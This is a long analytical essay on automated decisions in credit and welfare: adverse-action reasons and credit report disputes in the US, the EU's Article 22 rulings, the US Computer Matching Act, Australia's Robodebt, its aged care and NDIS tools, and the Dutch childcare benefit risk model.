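| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Her shortfall | Average of all applicants | Her shortfall |
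|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 50 | 60 | 10 | 80 | 30 |
| Share of card limits in use | 25 | 45 | 20 | 50 | 25 |
| Age of oldest account | 30 | 45 | 15 | 48 | 18 |
| Recent applications | 35 | 33 | none | 34 | none |
| Total | 140 | 183 | | 212 | |

If the lender gives two reasons, the first method produces the share of her card limits in use and the age of her oldest account. The second produces her payment record and the share of her card limits in use. Both lists are accurate, in that she lost points on every factor named.

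Suppose that her payment record contains a late payment that belongs to somebody else, and that without it she would get 95 points for that factor instead of 50. Her total would be 185 and she would get the loan. The first method doesn't show her this, so she might pay down her cards and wait for her accounts to age without ever checking the entry that caused the refusal. A third reason would have solved her problem, and the rules allow one because they don't fix the number of reasons, though the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help.

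### How often the files are wrong

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) measured errors in credit reports for its *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2012). Its contractor recruited 1,001 people, who reviewed 2,968 of their own credit reports with a trained helper and disputed any errors that could affect a score. The company behind the FICO score then recalculated the scores.

Of the participants, 262 (26 percent) disputed something, and 206 (21 percent) got at least one report changed. The score changed for 129 of them (13 percent), in most cases by less than 20 points. Fifty-two people (5.2 percent) gained enough points to move into a better risk tier for car loans. If the sample was representative, the same share of the 200 million adults with files would be about ten million people.

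Only 3.9 percent of the people invited took part, though the FTC found them similar to the others on most things that affect a score. The 21 percent figure counts only errors that a bureau agreed to change. Another 56 people disputed entries and got nothing changed, and 109 of the 206 who did get a change still had entries they considered wrong. Some of these people may have been mistaken. The study couldn't measure errors in people's favour, since participants mostly disputed negative entries. Participants also had help finding errors, which ordinary applicants don't have, so they probably found more than they would have alone.

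### What happened to a dispute

Suppose the woman with the wrongly reported late payment had found it in 2012 and mailed the bureau a bank letter proving the error. According to the CFPB, an employee would have chosen one or two codes from a list of 29 to describe her complaint. The bureaus resolved about 15 percent of account disputes themselves and sent the rest to the furnisher through an automated network called e-OSCAR. Each message could include up to 255 characters of explanation, but only 26 percent included any. The bureau generally would not have forwarded her letter.

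The furnisher would then typically have checked its own electronic records, where the mistake might have started, and the bureau would generally have accepted its answer. This is not independent verification, which means checking a flagged record against a separate source before acting on it.

The bureaus argued that codes could fairly summarise most disputes. They said they did not forward documents because of doubts about authenticity, privacy concerns and technical limits. The outcomes give the bureaus some support. Over 120 days in 2012, furnishers changed the disputed information in 61 percent of cases, deleted it in about 13 percent and confirmed it in 22 percent. However, many large furnishers automatically update an account when a dispute arrives, perhaps with a new balance, so an unknown share of those changes had nothing to do with the complaint. The FTC's more informative figures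 show that nearly four in five disputants got some change, but fewer than two in five had all their complaints resolved.

If the furnisher doesn't reply to a dispute in time, the bureau has to delete the entry or change it as the consumer asked, without anybody judging the evidence. This rule settled 16 percent of disputes in 2002 and 4 percent in 2012. It makes the company that made the claim lose the dispute if it stays silent, and furnishers seem to have responded by answering more often. The rule doesn't help consumers when a furnisher answers quickly but wrongly.

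Later complaints suggest that the process still frustrates people. PaymentsJournal reports that the CFPB received more than 700,000 complaints about the three bureaus in 2020 and 2021, and that the agency described consumers as caught between furnishers and bureaus. According to Cento Law, the CFPB sued Experian in January 2025, alleging that the company had failed to reinvestigate disputes properly.

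### Do stated reasons lead to corrections?

The evidence for this is thin. The CFPB estimated that people obtained up to 44 million copies of their files a year in 2010 and 2011. Only about 1 million of these came directly from the bureaus after a notice of refusal or of worse terms. Credit monitoring services accounted for 26 million, and free annual reports for nearly 16 million. So the notices, which the Senate committee called the "primary tool", led to only a small fraction of the copies people obtained.

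Those million people might still have found more errors than the rest, since they had a particular reason to look. The CFPB didn't count how many of them disputed an entry or got one corrected. The FTC gave its participants their reports and a helper, so its study can't show what a refusal letter would have achieved. A fairly cheap experiment could settle this. A lender could send some refused applicants the usual two reasons and others a list of the entries that lowered their scores most, then count the corrections and successful new applications in each group.

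The duty may also have had benefits other than getting wrong files fixed. A lender that must name the age of a car as a reason may decide to stop scoring applicants on it, and that change would not appear as a correction in the dispute figures.

### Reasons from a learned model

A scorecard deducts the same number of points for using 85 percent of one's card limits, whatever else is in the file. Many lenders now use learned models, in which the deduction can depend on everything else in the file. Sudjianto and Burakov studied one common kind, gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. In their simulation, one applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53 percent of her available credit. The delinquency was the main reason for her worse score when they compared her with a broad group of people who had just passed. With the same file and model, her credit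 use became the main reason when they compared her with passing applicants whose delinquency histories were closer to hers.

The invented scorecard above also had this weakness, so learned models didn't create it, but they add the difficulty that some factors matter only in combination. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a method for choosing reasons that starts from the profile of an approved applicant. It switches the factors one at a time to the refused applicant's values, in every possible order, and averages how much switching each factor adds to the predicted risk.

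Shanklin and colleagues show how this can mislead. Suppose a short credit history and heavy card use together add 4 units of risk, but neither adds anything alone. Each then adds 4 if it is counted after the other and nothing if it is counted before, so each averages 2. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, so a notice with two reasons names those. Yet correcting the card-use figure alone would remove all 4 units, more than correcting either named factor would. Shanklin and colleagues point out that the applicant would have no reason to check that figure.

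A lender could instead name the factor that would improve the score most if corrected alone, but this method misses both of two faults when either is enough to trigger the same penalty, because correcting one leaves the penalty in place. So a lender may know exactly how its model computed a score and still have to choose what counts as a principal reason, which is a policy choice, like the cut-off. If the aim is to get errors corrected, a lender should at least check which entries, if changed alone, would have reversed the refusal.

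A further problem is that language models can treat applicants unequally in the reasons they write, which an audit of refusal rates alone could miss. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) tested several small open models as mortgage underwriters, using pairs of applications that differed only in whether the property was in a mostly White or a minority neighbourhood. Mistral-7B refused the two versions at nearly the same rate. But among pairs in New York where it refused both, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for the version in a Hispanic neighbourhood and 2.56 for the one in a mostly White neighbourhood. These models are much weaker than the best available, and the experiment doesn't show that any lender uses them this way.

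### What American regulators require now

The CFPB said in 2022 that lenders using complex algorithms still had to give accurate reasons for refusing credit. In 2023 it said they could not tick reasons on its sample forms that didn't accurately describe the refusal. It withdrew both statements in 2025, the 2022 one on 12 May according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. But the statute, the notice rules in Regulation B and the official interpretation remain in force. A lender still can't plead that its model is too complex to explain, though it has less guidance on what a good explanation would be.

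The agency made a larger change in a rule it published in April 2026, which took effect on 21 July. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* explains that the CFPB no longer reads the Act as covering disparate impact, meaning practices that harm a protected group without intent to discriminate. Under the old reading, people could challenge a lending model based on its results, without knowing the reasons for its decisions. The stated reasons now matter more, and they are becoming harder to determine.

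### When the score is the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them significantly. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

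SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions, so OQ could not use Article 22 against it. She complained to a German data protection authority, which took no action, and then appealed. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that her case led to the EU Court of Justice's first interpretation of the article. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. On that basis, the EU court held in December 2023 that producing the score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, the bureau would owe no explanation because it hadn't decided, and the lender couldn't give one because it didn't have the information. Such scoring is therefore unlawful unless one of Article 22's exceptions applies.

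The ruling assigns responsibility according to who determines the result in practice, much as Albright's study did for bail. But its threshold is high. Kentucky's judges departed from the bail recommendation so often that a court might well find they had not drawn strongly on it. A bank could try to avoid the ruling by showing that its staff often depart from the score.

The next case, C-203/22, concerned what the explanation must contain. An Austrian phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, but *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that her credit score was good. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm that ran the check must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over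 the algorithm is not enough. If the firm claims a trade secret, it must show the material to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see.

The Court also suggested telling people how different data would have changed the result. In the scorecard example, the lender would write that without the late payment the applicant would have scored 185 and passed. That points directly to the error, which the American notice could leave out. But the Court only suggested this, and with a complex model the company might have hundreds of such changes to choose from.

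In September 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for failing to explain automated refusals of credit card applications. According to datenschutz notizen, the company had given the rejected applicants boilerplate answers, and Enforcement Tracker says that some of these applicants had good credit scores. The EU's AI Act also classes credit scoring as high-risk, but Leaseurope, a leasing trade body, reports that lawmakers have postponed the resulting duties from August 2026 to December 2027.

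The European Commission has proposed a change that may weaken Article 22. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) reads the proposal as turning a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. Under the proposal, a lender could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if an employee could have made it. EDRi fears that human intervention would then become a formality.

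## Matching benefit records by computer, from the 1980s to Robodebt

Welfare agencies, like lenders, often act on records that somebody else made. A wrong record can cost a claimant the income she already lives on, or leave her owing money to the state. To find people they may have overpaid, agencies compare the data in two or more computer files for similarities or differences, a practice called computer matching (Clarke and Dixon, 1994, *Computer-Matching*). A 1988 US law required agencies to check a match before acting on it. Australia's later matching scheme, Robodebt, left the checking to the claimant.

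### What a match can show

A matching program pairs records by an identifying number, or by name and date of birth, and compares an entry that should agree in both. It might compare the savings a claimant reported to a welfare office with the amount in her bank's records. If the difference is larger than a set threshold, the program flags her. Somebody has to set that threshold by deciding how small a discrepancy is worth a caseworker's time.

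A flag means only that two records disagree. Suppose a woman told the office that she had no savings, and the bank file shows $3,000 under her number. She may have hidden the account, or she may have closed it before she applied. A clerk may have mistyped a digit, or the money may be a burial fund that the programme's rules ignore. The flag looks the same in every case, and comparing the two files again won't show which explanation is right. Someone has to check another source, such as a bank statement. This is called independent verification, and credit bureaus usually left it out when they handled disputes.

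Matching ought to be safer than Burgess's parole table in one respect. Nobody in the 1930s could check in advance whether a particular prisoner would violate parole, but an agency can often easily establish whether a woman had $3,000 in March. If it skips that check, it can't claim that it had no way of knowing.

### What the 1988 Act required

American agencies had justified matching with projected savings of billions of dollars, but often lacked the data to support those projections, according to GAO's *Computer Matching* (1993). GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, audits the federal government for Congress. The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 was meant to produce better analysis and to protect the people whose records were matched.

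Under the Act, an agency could not refuse, cut or stop someone's benefit because of a match until it had independently verified the information. It also had to tell the person what it had found and give them 30 days to contest it. Before running a match, the agency had to analyse the costs and benefits, and a data integrity board of its own senior officials had to approve the written agreement for exchanging files with the other body.

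Verification and notice protected individual claimants, while the analysis and the board were meant to stop matches that weren't worth running. A claimant could not stop such a match by winning an appeal.

### Which duties agencies met only on paper

GAO's *Computer Matching Act* (1991) examined how states handled the verification and notice rules in three welfare programmes. By June 1990 more than half of the states had adopted both rules, though they expected the rules to be costly and hoped Congress would change them. Almost all the states that had adopted the notice rule gave people 30 to 40 days. Half of the states that used matching verified only some of the data they received from the Social Security Administration, although the Act required them to verify all of it. Twenty-six states estimated the cost of the notice rule, with figures ranging from $20,000 to $10.4 million. GAO found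 many of these estimates poorly supported.

The states had a reasonable argument about verification. The Social Security Administration pays the pensions itself, so its records are very good evidence of how much it paid someone. Congress accepted a version of this argument in November 1990. It let a board waive verification if the data showed only who received a federal benefit and how much, and there was high confidence that they were accurate. It also let a programme keep its own response period, even one shorter than 30 days.

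For its 1993 report, GAO identified 71 matching programmes at 14 federal agencies, covered by 447 agreements, and reviewed 277 of them in depth. Clarke and Dixon's journal published the results. In 41 percent of cases, nobody had tried to estimate the costs, the benefits or both. In the other 59 percent, the estimates left out reasonable costs and benefits and gave inadequate support for the claimed savings, and nobody checked after the match whether they were right.

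GAO found no case in which a board had refused a proposed match or permanently cancelled an existing one. This probably reflects weak screening rather than sound proposals, because the boards generally accepted cost-benefit analyses despite what GAO called "severe methodological flaws". Agencies therefore treated analysis and board approval largely as a formality, while the verification and notice requirements did change what many states did. The audits measured compliance, not how many people wrongly lost benefits.

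Board members had the power to stop a match, but they seem to have faced no consequences for approving a bad one, and they worked for the agency that wanted the match. Gary Condit, the congressman who released the report, asked whether anyone could expect agencies to police their own handling of personal data.

The Act remains part of federal privacy law. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records with one another in order to find waste and fraud. The order applies only as far as the law allows, so agencies must still verify and notify, but the boards have more to review.

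### Dividing a year's wages by 26

Australia's benefit agency, Centrelink, had long compared its records with the tax office's, and its officers investigated the discrepancies. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, describes Robodebt as little more than full automation of this process by removing the human investigation. The government approved the scheme in 2015. The software was rules-based and made no predictions about people.

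Australian unemployment and student benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, often a whole year. If a claimant didn't supply fortnightly figures, the software spread the total evenly. For example, if a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and then nothing for 13, the software treated her A$26,000 total as A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights.

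A simplified example shows how this creates a debt. Suppose the benefit is A$600 a fortnight, and a claimant can earn A$200 a fortnight before each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. The woman claimed nothing while she worked. After she lost her job, she correctly received A$600 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, or A$7,800. But the software uses her averaged income of A$1,000 a fortnight, which is A$800 over the free amount and would reduce her benefit by A$400. It calculates that she should have received A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in all, and that she owes A$5,200.

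The table compares her with two other women who had exactly the same wages.

| Claimant | Benefit paid | Correct benefit | Benefit on averaged income | True debt | Averaged debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked, then lost her job and claimed | A$7,800 | A$7,800 | A$2,600 | none | A$5,200 |
| Claimed all year and declared every dollar | A$7,800 | A$7,800 | A$5,200 | none | A$2,600 |
| Claimed in full while hiding her wages, then stopped claiming | A$7,800 | none | A$2,600 | A$7,800 | A$5,200 |

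The honest woman in the top row and the dishonest one in the bottom row receive the same bill, and it is wrong for both. Averaging discards the only information that distinguishes them, which is when each woman earned her money. A few payslips would have supplied it. The method is accurate for someone whose pay is steady all year, but Carney notes that government departments already held data showing that claimants' incomes often weren't.

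### The claimant had to disprove the debt

When the two sets of records disagreed, Centrelink sent the claimant a letter directing her to a website, where she could confirm or correct the tax office's figure. If she didn't reply, or couldn't give fortnightly details, Centrelink based a debt on her averaged income. It called this process the Online Compliance Intervention.

Normally whoever claims a debt has to prove it. Carney lists the reversal of this burden among the scheme's legal faults, along with the averaging and the failure to apply the correct standard of proof. An average didn't show what a person had earned in any given fortnight, so the debts had no evidence behind them. Instead, the benefit recipient had to produce evidence, which might mean finding payslips from a job several years earlier at a café that might have since closed.

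Under Robodebt, a claimant who didn't answer the letter lost, even if she had moved house and never saw it. The American credit rules instead put the deadline on the furnisher, the company that supplied the disputed information, which loses the dispute if it doesn't answer in time. Such a deadline works best on a party with the records and staff to meet it. Centrelink could have asked employers for payroll figures, but a former claimant often had neither the documents nor any idea why she needed them.

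Dropping the investigation also removed a limit on the number of mistakes. When an officer had to look into each discrepancy, Centrelink couldn't raise more debts than its officers had time for. Once letters could go out without an officer checking the discrepancy, the number of debts depended on how many records disagreed.

### Warnings, lost appeals and a court case

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that averaging income in this way did not comply with the legislation. The proposal to ministers in 2015 nevertheless said that no change in the law was needed. In 2018 an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, gave the department draft advice that the averaging was unlawful, and the department never asked for a final version.

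If advice stays in draft, officials can truthfully tell a minister or an ombudsman that they hold no final advice against the scheme, and nobody more senior has to act on it. Carney quotes the social theorist Robert van Krieken, who saw in the affair a "systemic, wilful ignorance" in the relationship between law, bureaucracy and politics. Thompson's limit on ignorance as an excuse applies especially strongly here, because these officials had the particular objection in writing as well as a general reason to expect trouble.

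Claimants could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could decide a case afresh on all the facts. Some won, and by February 2017 these applicants knew that a crude automated calculation had produced their debts. Carney ruled against the method as a tribunal member that year, so he is not a neutral observer, though the courts and the Royal Commission later agreed with him about the law.

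The losses didn't change the scheme because decisions at the tribunal's first level were unpublished and didn't bind the agency in other cases. If the government had appealed, a higher level would have issued a public ruling, but it accepted the individual losses and kept sending the same letters. Carney calls this gaming the review system. He adds that the ombudsman's office didn't scrutinise the scheme's legality, that ministers deflected the social media campaign #NotMyDebt, and that parliamentary committees lacked the expert submissions and staff to find the legal flaw.

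Robodebt was therefore not quite an accountability sink for a claimant who appealed, because she could reach someone able to cancel her debt. But most people didn't appeal, and the tribunal's decision about her debt didn't change the procedure that had produced it. For appeals to correct the method as well as individual results, an agency needs a rule that it must either contest an adverse decision in public or apply it to everyone in the same position.

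On 27 November 2019, in *Amato*, the Federal Court declared one woman's debt unlawful, and the government conceded this. Robodebt had by then been running for more than three years. Carney contrasts this delay with a 1977 High Court case about unemployment payments, in which the claimants got a ruling within months. He also doubts that tribunals, ombudsmen or Parliament would have stopped Robodebt if it had been harmful but legal.

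The scheme raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, by Carney's figures. It collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them, according to InQld's *Gross betrayal dishonesty and collusion ministers ignored or dismissed robodebt concerns* (2023). A 2020 settlement worth A$1.2 billion consisted largely of refunds and cancelled debts. The victims later appealed because they thought the compensation was too low, and on 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million. Carney puts the total cost of redress at about A$2.4 billion.

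Ministers had expected the scheme to save A$4.7 billion. InQld reports that it saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million, so it lost money even before the compensation. GAO complained in 1993 that American agencies rarely checked their projected savings after a match. A similar check in Australia might have embarrassed the government years before the court did, without anyone having to win a legal argument.

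### What the Royal Commission found about named people

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in July 2023, after 46 days of hearings. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (JURIST, *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution*, 2023). The report's preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), remarks on how little interest anyone had shown in making sure the scheme was legal, and describes "dishonesty and collusion" to hide its lack of a legal basis.

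The commission judged individuals, unlike the American inquiry into the September 11 attacks. Scott Morrison, later prime minister, had taken the proposal to cabinet as social services minister. He testified that officials had told him income averaging was an established practice. According to *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*, the commission rejected this evidence "as untrue". It also found that he had allowed cabinet to be misled. Morrison has rejected the findings against him.

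Stuart Robert, a later minister, had publicly defended the accuracy of the debts. Shorten, a political opponent who was then the responsible minister, read out the finding that Robert had cited statistics "which he knew could not be right". Robert said that ministers have to support government policy. The commission answered that nothing compels a minister to make false statements to do that. Even Weber asked only officials, not politicians, to act as if they agreed with a policy.

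The commission also found that Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department that ran the scheme, did nothing of substance when she received information indicating that the scheme was illegal. It found that another minister, Alan Tudge, abused his power by using information about claimants in the media to discourage criticism.

These findings make Robodebt a case of fragmented responsibility rather than a responsibility void. Different people wrote the proposal, took it to cabinet and held back the legal advice, and it was possible to say what each had done wrong. It was harder to make anyone bear the consequences. The commission's recommendations to refer several people for civil or criminal action were in a sealed chapter, so the public couldn't see who they were or why they were referred. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that twelve current and former officials had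 breached the code of conduct, but it had no power to punish those who had already left.

### An aged care tool that assessors can't overrule

In November 2025, two years after that report, Australia began using an algorithm to decide how much help older people receive at home. An assessor visits the person and records the person's answers and test results in the Integrated Assessment Tool, and the algorithm then assigns a funding level. *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, from the national audit office (ANAO), describes the algorithm as rules-based, so it is not a learned system either, although its designers used data from about 22,000 trial assessments.

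The important change was to assessors' power to override the tool. Under the staff guidance in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), assessors could still override it to recommend certain short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care, or a permanent place in a residential home. They were not allowed to use the override to move someone between levels of ongoing home support, such as from level 3 to level 4. In its talking points, the department said it had "clarified" when staff could override the algorithm, but critics saw the change as taking power away from assessors. HelloCare (2026) reports that assessors had expected to use their clinical judgement, and that Lynda Henderson, who served on the tool's design group, called the result a fundamental betrayal of what the group had intended.

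Under the guidance, an assessor who thinks a woman needs slightly more help at home can't give it to her, but can recommend that she move into a residential home, even though the programme's purpose is to keep people in their own homes. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) argues that flaws in the tool, along with long waits and higher charges, may in some cases be undermining that purpose.

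The department's main reason is consistency. Funding is limited, and the department wants people with the same clinical needs to get the same amount, whoever assesses them. It also says assessors still use their judgement, because they choose among 11 clinical instruments and decide how to record what they see. The argument for consistency is serious, because most judges did worse than a bail algorithm when they overrode it, and nobody has shown that aged care assessors would do better.

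The argument about judgement is weaker. An assessor who has recorded the facts correctly but disagrees with the result has no honest way to change it. Next time, she may be tempted to adjust her answers so that the algorithm gives the level she thinks is right. If many assessors did this, the department would be refining its algorithm with data that its own rule had distorted. It would be better to let assessors record the level they would have chosen, even if it had no effect, so that the department could later check whether their level or the algorithm's had better fitted people's needs.

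The evidence that the tool works as a final decision-maker is thin. Taylor Fry, a consultancy, reviewed the 2023 trial data for the department and called it prudent to run such a system for a time before letting it determine funding directly. It said it had not examined whether the tool was good enough to replace a human decision-maker. The department also cites more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that it used to adjust the algorithm. But the ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations covered earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation (EconoTimes, *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions*, 2026).

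People soon began to contest the results. Some had asked for a reassessment because their health had got worse, and were given less support, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. The department had received 834 requests for internal review by mid-2026. Aged Care Guide gives the outcomes of 541 requests: the department affirmed 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, people withdrew 215 requests, and 102 requests had no legal standing. Reviewers therefore changed or set aside 59 percent of the decisions they ruled on. People with strong grounds are the most likely to ask for a review, so this figure is a poor guide to the error rate across all assessments. But it suggests that many wrong results were getting past assessors who might have caught some of them.

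In October 2026 the ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. The ombudsman objected that assessors had no legal authority to replace a result, even one they judged clinically inappropriate, and that the public couldn't work out how answers became funding levels. The investigation didn't test whether the clinical results were right or count how often they were wrong. The department had published information about the algorithm on 6 October, but the ombudsman couldn't yet tell whether an outside expert could use it to reproduce a result. Whether an outside expert can reproduce a result is a good practical test of disclosure, and it is stricter than anything the American credit rules require.

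The ombudsman recommended letting officials substitute their own decision if a result was clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The government plans a narrower measure, a review route for exceptional circumstances, from January 2027, and has commissioned an independent review. In 2026 the Senate passed an opposition bill that would restore officials' power to override results, but Aged Care Insite reports that the government moved to shut down debate on it. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that by late November a Senate committee was also calling for an immediate change in the law.

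### Judgement by computer in disability support

The next scheme goes further because it openly covers decisions that call for judgement. The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for people with disabilities, and the government wants to slow the growth of its cost. A 2026 bill for the scheme provided for computers to make "evaluative determinations". iTnews quotes the official explanation, which defines these as exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind.

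The government presents automation as a way to handle "low-value, routine claims" that meet clearly defined criteria, and few people object to a computer approving those. Edward Santow, a former human rights commissioner, and his colleague Sarah Sacher argue in an article for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) that the bill covered far more, including decisions about a person's support needs and access to funding. They also object that the bill removed ordinary internal review by a more senior officer for automated decisions. Instead, the head of the agency could intervene at their discretion. Santow and Sacher point out that immigration officials use this kind of power only in highly exceptional cases.

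NDIS (2026) confirms that Parliament has passed the new laws. SBS News' *How will the NDIS changes impact you?* (2026) reports that the Senate approved them in August with support from the opposition Coalition, while a key assessment tool was still unfinished. Parliament therefore passed the changes before anyone could examine the tool they rely on.

Legal authority for automated judgement also changes what a court can do. Robodebt ended because the legislation didn't permit the government to average people's incomes. If the law allows a computer to make a judgement, a person challenging it can't use that argument. She would have to show a fault in the decision about her, which may be hard to find without clear reasons or ordinary internal review. Looking ahead to future schemes, Carney concludes that Australia has restored adequate ways to correct individual errors but has neglected harm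 that affects a whole class of people.

### A framework without a law

The Royal Commission had recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor and audit them. The government accepted both recommendations. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024) records a public consultation from November 2024 to January 2025, which drew more than 40 submissions. In July 2026, iTnews reported that the government had given the attorney-general the job of developing the framework. The aged care tool and the NDIS changes both went ahead while there were still no general rules.

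Even finding out where agencies use automation is difficult. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner looked at the websites of 23 agencies that have legal authority to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they did so, and nine more mentioned automation without confirming that they used it. None had published a policy on its use.

Older systems are also coming back into service. Brookes (2026), in *'Flawed and dangerous' welfare compliance reboot*, reported in October that some of the most severe automated penalties for jobseekers would resume, more than two years after the government began suspending them over an error-riddled computer system. The employment department said it was making the necessary software changes and improving staff training, but welfare advocates replied that the department hadn't shown how it had dealt with the unlawful decisions. Machine-learning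 systems may follow, though iTnews' *Services Australia describes fraud, debt-related machine learning use cases* reports that the benefit agency described its debt and fraud experiments as a "long, long way" from being ready for use.

On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of Parliament, introduced a bill to put both of the Royal Commission's recommendations into law. According to her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), it would make agencies disclose where they automate decisions, require human oversight and a power of override for high-risk decisions, and give people a right to a fast review. Chaney accepts that automation can handle routine decisions faster and more consistently than people, but she objects that the government fixes one system at a time, after many people have complained. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that organisations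 for older people and people with disabilities support the bill. Private members' bills in Australia rarely pass without the government's backing.

The override in Chaney's bill addresses the main complaint about the aged care tool, but it wouldn't by itself have stopped Robodebt, where the tribunal could already overturn debts and did. The monitoring body matters more for a scheme like that, and America's data integrity boards are a poor precedent. Their members worked for the agencies that wanted the matches, and GAO never found a board that had refused one. A monitor outside the agencies, with the power to suspend a system and a duty to publish its reasons, would at least have less reason to approve everything.

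## Strict rules and a learned risk score in Dutch childcare benefits

Robodebt's software made no predictions, so its harm came entirely from a rule and the people who kept applying it. The Dutch childcare benefit had both harsh rules and a learned system. The tax authority was already reclaiming large sums from parents between 2008 and 2010, before it introduced the learned system in 2013. Because the rules came first, we can roughly estimate how much harm the model added.

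The benefit refunds part of what parents pay for registered childcare. About 583,000 households received it, according to a 2020 investigation by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority. Toeslagen, the tax authority's benefits office, pays the money in advance and relies on parents to report changes. One of its managers noted in 2009 that people often failed to report them because the rules were complicated and they didn't know the consequences.

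### Losing the whole benefit over a small error

Parents must pay part of the childcare bill themselves. Until October 2019, an official could treat the whole benefit as unjustified and reclaim it if some information was missing or a parent had left a small part of her own share unpaid, according to a letter to parliament (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2021).

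Suppose a nursery charges €12,000 a year, of which the benefit covers €11,000, and the mother pays €900 of her €1,000 share. A proportionate correction would cost her less than €100, but under the all-or-nothing reading she would have to repay the full €11,000. Parents on low incomes received the largest benefits, so they could have to repay the most.

A parent who couldn't repay at once could ask for a personal payment plan, but officials refused one to anybody they had labelled as acting with "intent or gross negligence". In some periods, a debt above a certain amount was enough for officials to apply that label. The all-or-nothing rule inflated the debt, and officials then treated its size as a sign of bad faith. Some families ended up below the subsistence level. The journalist Melissa Heikkilä describes a mother named Leysner who at first thought her tax bill was a big mistake, and whose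 ordeal lasted nine years.

Toeslagen also investigated parents in groups. From 2013 to 2019 a team known as CAF looked for fraud organised by a go-between, such as a childcare agency. If the team suspected an agency, officials could review the parents who used it. One of these parents, Dulce Gonçalves Tavares, testified that she later read in her file how officials had discussed them: "no mercy, just everything to zero". Evidence against an agency is weak evidence against any one parent who used it, but the parents had to produce the paperwork, much as Robodebt's claimants did.

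### A model built over a long weekend

On 21 April 2013 a television programme reported that people from Bulgaria were defrauding the benefits system. *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), the 2024 inquiry report of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, describes what followed. Four days after the broadcast, the head of the tax authority and two managers decided to speed up work on a risk model that the consultancy Deloitte was helping to design. Staff developed, tested and started using the model between 27 and 30 April, without writing a functional design. Deloitte assumed that assessing the effects on privacy was Toeslagen's job, but Toeslagen didn't do it.

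Experienced staff proposed the inputs, called indicators. For childcare these included income, single parenthood, Dutch nationality (yes or no) and the age of the applicant's citizen service number. A number issued long after the applicant's birth is a sign that she immigrated. The software then used past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect to find the indicators and threshold values that best separated the two groups. It weighed the indicators in combination. For instance, having two people registered at an address is normal for a parent and child but odd in a childcare claim if both are adults. The weights also shifted as staff added new examples, so the ministry later said it couldn't isolate the effect of any one indicator on the score.

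A 2010 memo proposed an example scorecard that gave an applicant 10 points for a foreign nationality, 30 for being Nigerian or Dominican, and minus 50 for having assets. Anyone who read the scorecard could see the discrimination, but the later learned model concealed such discrimination because it had no fixed number of points for nationality that a critic could cite.

The model's training examples were another weakness, because many came from officials' reviews. Under the strict reading of the rules, a missing document could make an application incorrect. The model may therefore have become good at finding parents who struggled with paperwork, whether or not they were entitled to the money.

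### What the reviewing official knew

Toeslagen ran the model every month before paying out. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring new applications and changes, and staffing levels effectively determined how many. New applicants got no money until the review was over, while existing claimants kept receiving their old amount. The model never determined whether anyone was entitled to a benefit.

Aukje de Vries, the responsible junior minister, told parliament in *Beantwoording van Kamervragen Azarkan (DENK) over het Risicoclassificatiemodel van Toeslagen* (2022) that reviewers received only the applicant's citizen number and no reason for the selection. She presented this as a protection, since the number alone gave reviewers no basis for discrimination. But it also meant that reviewers could not notice when the grounds for suspicion were poor, or tell parents what those grounds were. Reviewers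 had to look for anything wrong, and under the rules almost any gap counted. De Vries added that nobody could determine why the model included nationality, because staff had not recorded their reasons for choosing indicators.

### Who could have stopped it

Deloitte warned in 2016 that Toeslagen wasn't retraining the model regularly, that its staff didn't understand the scores, and that responsibility for the quality of selection was inadequate. Toeslagen kept using the model until November 2019 and passed the scores on to other teams.

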